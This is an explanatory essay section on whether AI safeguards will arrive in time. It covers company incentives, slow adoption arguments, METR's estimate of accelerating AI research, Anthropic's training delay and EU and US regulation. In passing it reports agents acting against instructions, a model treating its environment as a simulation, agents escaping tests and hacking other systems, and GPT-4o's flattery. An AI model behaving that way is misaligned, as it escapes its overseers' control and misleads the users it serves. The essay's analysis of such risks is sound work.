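Safeguards against a misaligned model protect people only if developers build them before something goes badly wrong. Kurzweil expected a lethal threat to draw a much stronger response than computer viruses had, but by 2026 Gates thought the world was not preparing. AI companies and governments did respond that year, which provides some evidence for judging Kurzweil's expectation.

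### Who pays for a fault

A company that sells faulty software usually bears only part of the harm. When Slammer spread, Microsoft's customers cleaned up their own machines, and airline passengers who had never bought the software had their flights cancelled. Suppose a fault would do $50 million of damage and preventing it would cost $10 million. Prevention is worthwhile for society. But if the maker would bear only a tenth of the damage, through refunds and lost sales, it would spend $10 million to save $5 million. It will probably sell the software as it is and patch it later.

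Prevention can also take time, and in a race each week of delay has a price. A company that considers only its own finances will prevent a fault if

*s* × *H* > *c* + *d* × *w*,

where *H* is the expected damage, *s* is the share of it that the company bears, *c* is the cost of prevention, *w* is the number of weeks it takes, and *d* is what the company loses for each week of delay. For an AI developer *d* can be large. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts American AI companies rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that stops for a few months could therefore lose its lead.

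The formula partly supports Kurzweil, since a graver threat means a larger *H* and a stronger reason to act. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so once the damage would exceed that amount, a worse threat gives its owners no stronger financial reason to prevent it. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of a disaster for which it would be fully liable. If the disaster would do $500 billion of damage, the owners' expected loss is $500 million. If it would do $50 trillion of damage, the total expected loss is a hundred times larger, but the owners' expected loss is still $500 million.

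Executives and investors would also suffer in a catastrophe, so they have reasons beyond profit to be careful. Those reasons are weaker if they expect a rival to take the same risk anyway, because they would lose their lead by holding back and remove little of the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote this. Karpf thinks regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and doubts that the industry should be left to police itself.

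Markets also give companies a reason to fix problems, because unreliable AI is hard to sell for important work. Few companies would let a model handle their payments if it sometimes invented invoices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a similar pressure in recruitment, part of what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admits that this works best for whichever company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

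Investors did not obviously punish caution either. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced a delay to its next model. But the rise may have had other causes. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) mentions rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Customers can punish only the faults they notice and dislike. GPT-4o's flattery came partly from training on users' ratings, so customer feedback made that fault worse. Customers have also kept buying from companies whose models have well-known faults. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to make companies fix an AI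 agent that deletes customers' files, but much less likely to make them fix one whose faults have not appeared in any situation customers have tried.

### The case that there will be time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that people will have time to adapt. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. The essay distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in the laboratory does not cause an equally sudden change in the world.

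Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, factories had electric motors but had gained little productivity from them. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, retrained workers and gave them more freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

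Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because a car that learns by driving can kill someone, while a chess program can play millions of games against itself in hours. Hospitals have had reason to be careful too. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. After failures like this, organisations and regulators demand more evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting delay gives society time to correct mistakes before anyone relies heavily on a system.

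Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer *resilience* to control. They want society to become better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whichever AI system causes it. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These limit the damage without anyone having to make each trading program safe. Firewalls similarly limited the damage to computers that still had faults. By contrast, they argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

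AI improved a great deal over the next year and a half, and the two restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect models to keep improving quickly but still think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning one company's models cannot protect people from everyone else's. They therefore call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

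Usage figures still partly support them. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. Todd's revenue figures suggest faster adoption, although a few heavy users can account for a lot of revenue.

Slow adoption may not protect people from the most serious dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from its use and not from its development. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because the models were in a test and no customer had adopted them. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research long before a hospital or a bank would adopt it. If automated research led to a dangerous system inside one company, slow adoption elsewhere would not have delayed it.

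Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but doubt it is close. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which will show whether the gap lasts.

### Barak on the speed of institutions

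In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay on Windows on Theory, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak says he thinks markets and institutions adapt too slowly for AI to become safe by default. He still finds "some truth" in a version of the optimists' argument. On this view, preventing harm and following people's intentions are abilities, like writing code, so they should improve as companies put more resources into them. Customers will also pay for more safety as they use AI for more important work. Barak thinks the argument applies especially to agents, which are of little use unless people can trust them to act.

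Barak uses aviation, the optimists' favourite example, to show how slowly safety can improve. Modern airlines have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. He expected AI to reach roughly human level between 2027 and 2029, two to four years after he wrote, and to exceed people in more and more areas over a similar period. He compares this to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade. Safety is also harder to measure in AI. Airlines can count safe landings, but a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can use intelligence.

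His other example, from computer security, is MD5, a method for turning a file into a short code that works like a fingerprint, so that people can check whether anyone has altered the file. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020. Better methods existed throughout those last sixteen years, but the owners of these systems had not switched to them.

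Barak therefore doubts that companies can wait until AI is good enough to solve the problem for them. He expects no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful agents. Even a brilliant discovery would need systems ready to apply it, just as finding a software fault helps little if the maker can't deliver patches securely. He wants companies to always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety, including monitoring models in use.

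Barak is not pessimistic about the final outcome, since the last of his six thoughts is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that institutions change slowly. This delays the use of AI, which gives defenders time, but it also delays the defences. Resilience depends on the same hospitals, regulators and companies that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades to adopt AI. Their argument is strongest if the danger spreads no faster than adoption.

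### How fast the models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside evidence on speed, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that estimate is right and a safeguard takes a year to build, the models will improve during that year about as much as they used to in two years.

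*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR reached this figure. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, records of computing power and staffing, and performance data on released and unreleased models. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

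The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

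Commentators disagree more about what follows from the estimate than about the estimate itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation to full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without people, but allows that the estimate could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. Kapoor and colleagues' rejected papers suggest that one bottleneck might be checking results, since research that matters usually has no known answer to check against.

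Faster AI research might also speed up safety work, leaving the balance between the two unchanged. OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals in about a week. But if AI helps most with tasks that have clear answers, it will do more to raise test scores than to find out whether a model is honest.

Anthropic's warning system had trouble keeping up with its models. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically sped up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that it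 already had. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### What the companies did

Several AI companies had slowed down before November. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training after their agents took real-world actions against instructions. In Anthropic's case, the model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation. Some people in the industry credited an open letter for the pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many people believe works at OpenAI, hoped that next time companies would act "proactively before there's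 any absurd loss of control events".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on improving later ones.

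This is evidence for Kurzweil's view, because the company acted on an anticipated danger and gave up some of its lead. But Anthropic has delayed for longer before, when much less was at stake. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The two delays are not quite comparable, since the earlier one postponed a release, the current one postpones training, and Anthropic was then a small company with no product on sale.

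The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with its model that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports this estimate but thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A waiting period does more if a company applies it to every new model, because that slows the research itself. Amodei also wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

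| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up. The figures for the longer wait also depend on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

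Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", and both he and Lifland could be right. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, so the delay may weaken Anthropic's competitive position considerably while hardly changing when the danger arrives. Because companies are racing each other, one company's restraint gains little time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a slowdown of many years would probably require an international agreement.

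Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and saying that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Amodei answers that stopping is infeasible, and that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and deprive people of great benefits. The comparison also assumes that the canyon's edge is nearby, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

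### What governments did

Governments can change the incentives for every company at once. A fine makes a developer bear more of the harm, and a rule that applies to all rivals makes delay less of a disadvantage, because nobody gains a lead by skipping the fixes.

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers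 argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act does not apply to the kind of accident that prompted the planned investigations.

The EU has also postponed part of the Act. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and education, will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028.

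By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

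Two states have acted sooner, California with SB 53 and New York with the RAISE Act. According to Lawfare, both laws include provisions that apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The revenue threshold exempts most small companies from these provisions, but it could also exempt one that builds a dangerous model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that legislation moves slowly for good reasons, but he finds the mismatch with AI's pace "very painful". He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equal of a country of geniuses in that time.

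### Comparison with past hazards

Most past fixes took much longer than the periods now being discussed for AI. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about the ozone layer to a treaty, and the United States took 37 years after the Grand Canyon crash to require collision-avoidance equipment. If Barak's forecast is roughly right and AI safety takes as long as either of these, the fixes will come years too late.

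These figures are a rough guide at best, because they depend on the starting date. Amodei dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, ten years before the European Commission received its powers, which is slightly less time than the ozone treaty took. Counting from Joy's warning in 2000 gives 26 years, about as long as the Y2K repairs took. The Commission's power to inspect and fine is also far from a working remedy.

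People took decades to deal with some past hazards because they had the time, as they did with Y2K until the deadline drew near. How long a fix took therefore doesn't show how quickly people could have made it. However, AI has no deadline that everyone accepts.

Fixes are easier to apply to AI in one respect. Patches for the old worms had to reach hundreds of thousands of separate machines. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and a company that keeps its model on its own servers can replace it for every user within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Fixes can't reach models with published weights as quickly.

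The comparison between AI and earlier hazards is most useful for similar kinds of response. Developers have corrected some faults within days, in both trained models and ordinary software. Companies can reorganise their staff in months. Laws have taken years, both for AI and for earlier hazards. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its new powers under the Act more than five years later. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until mid-2028.
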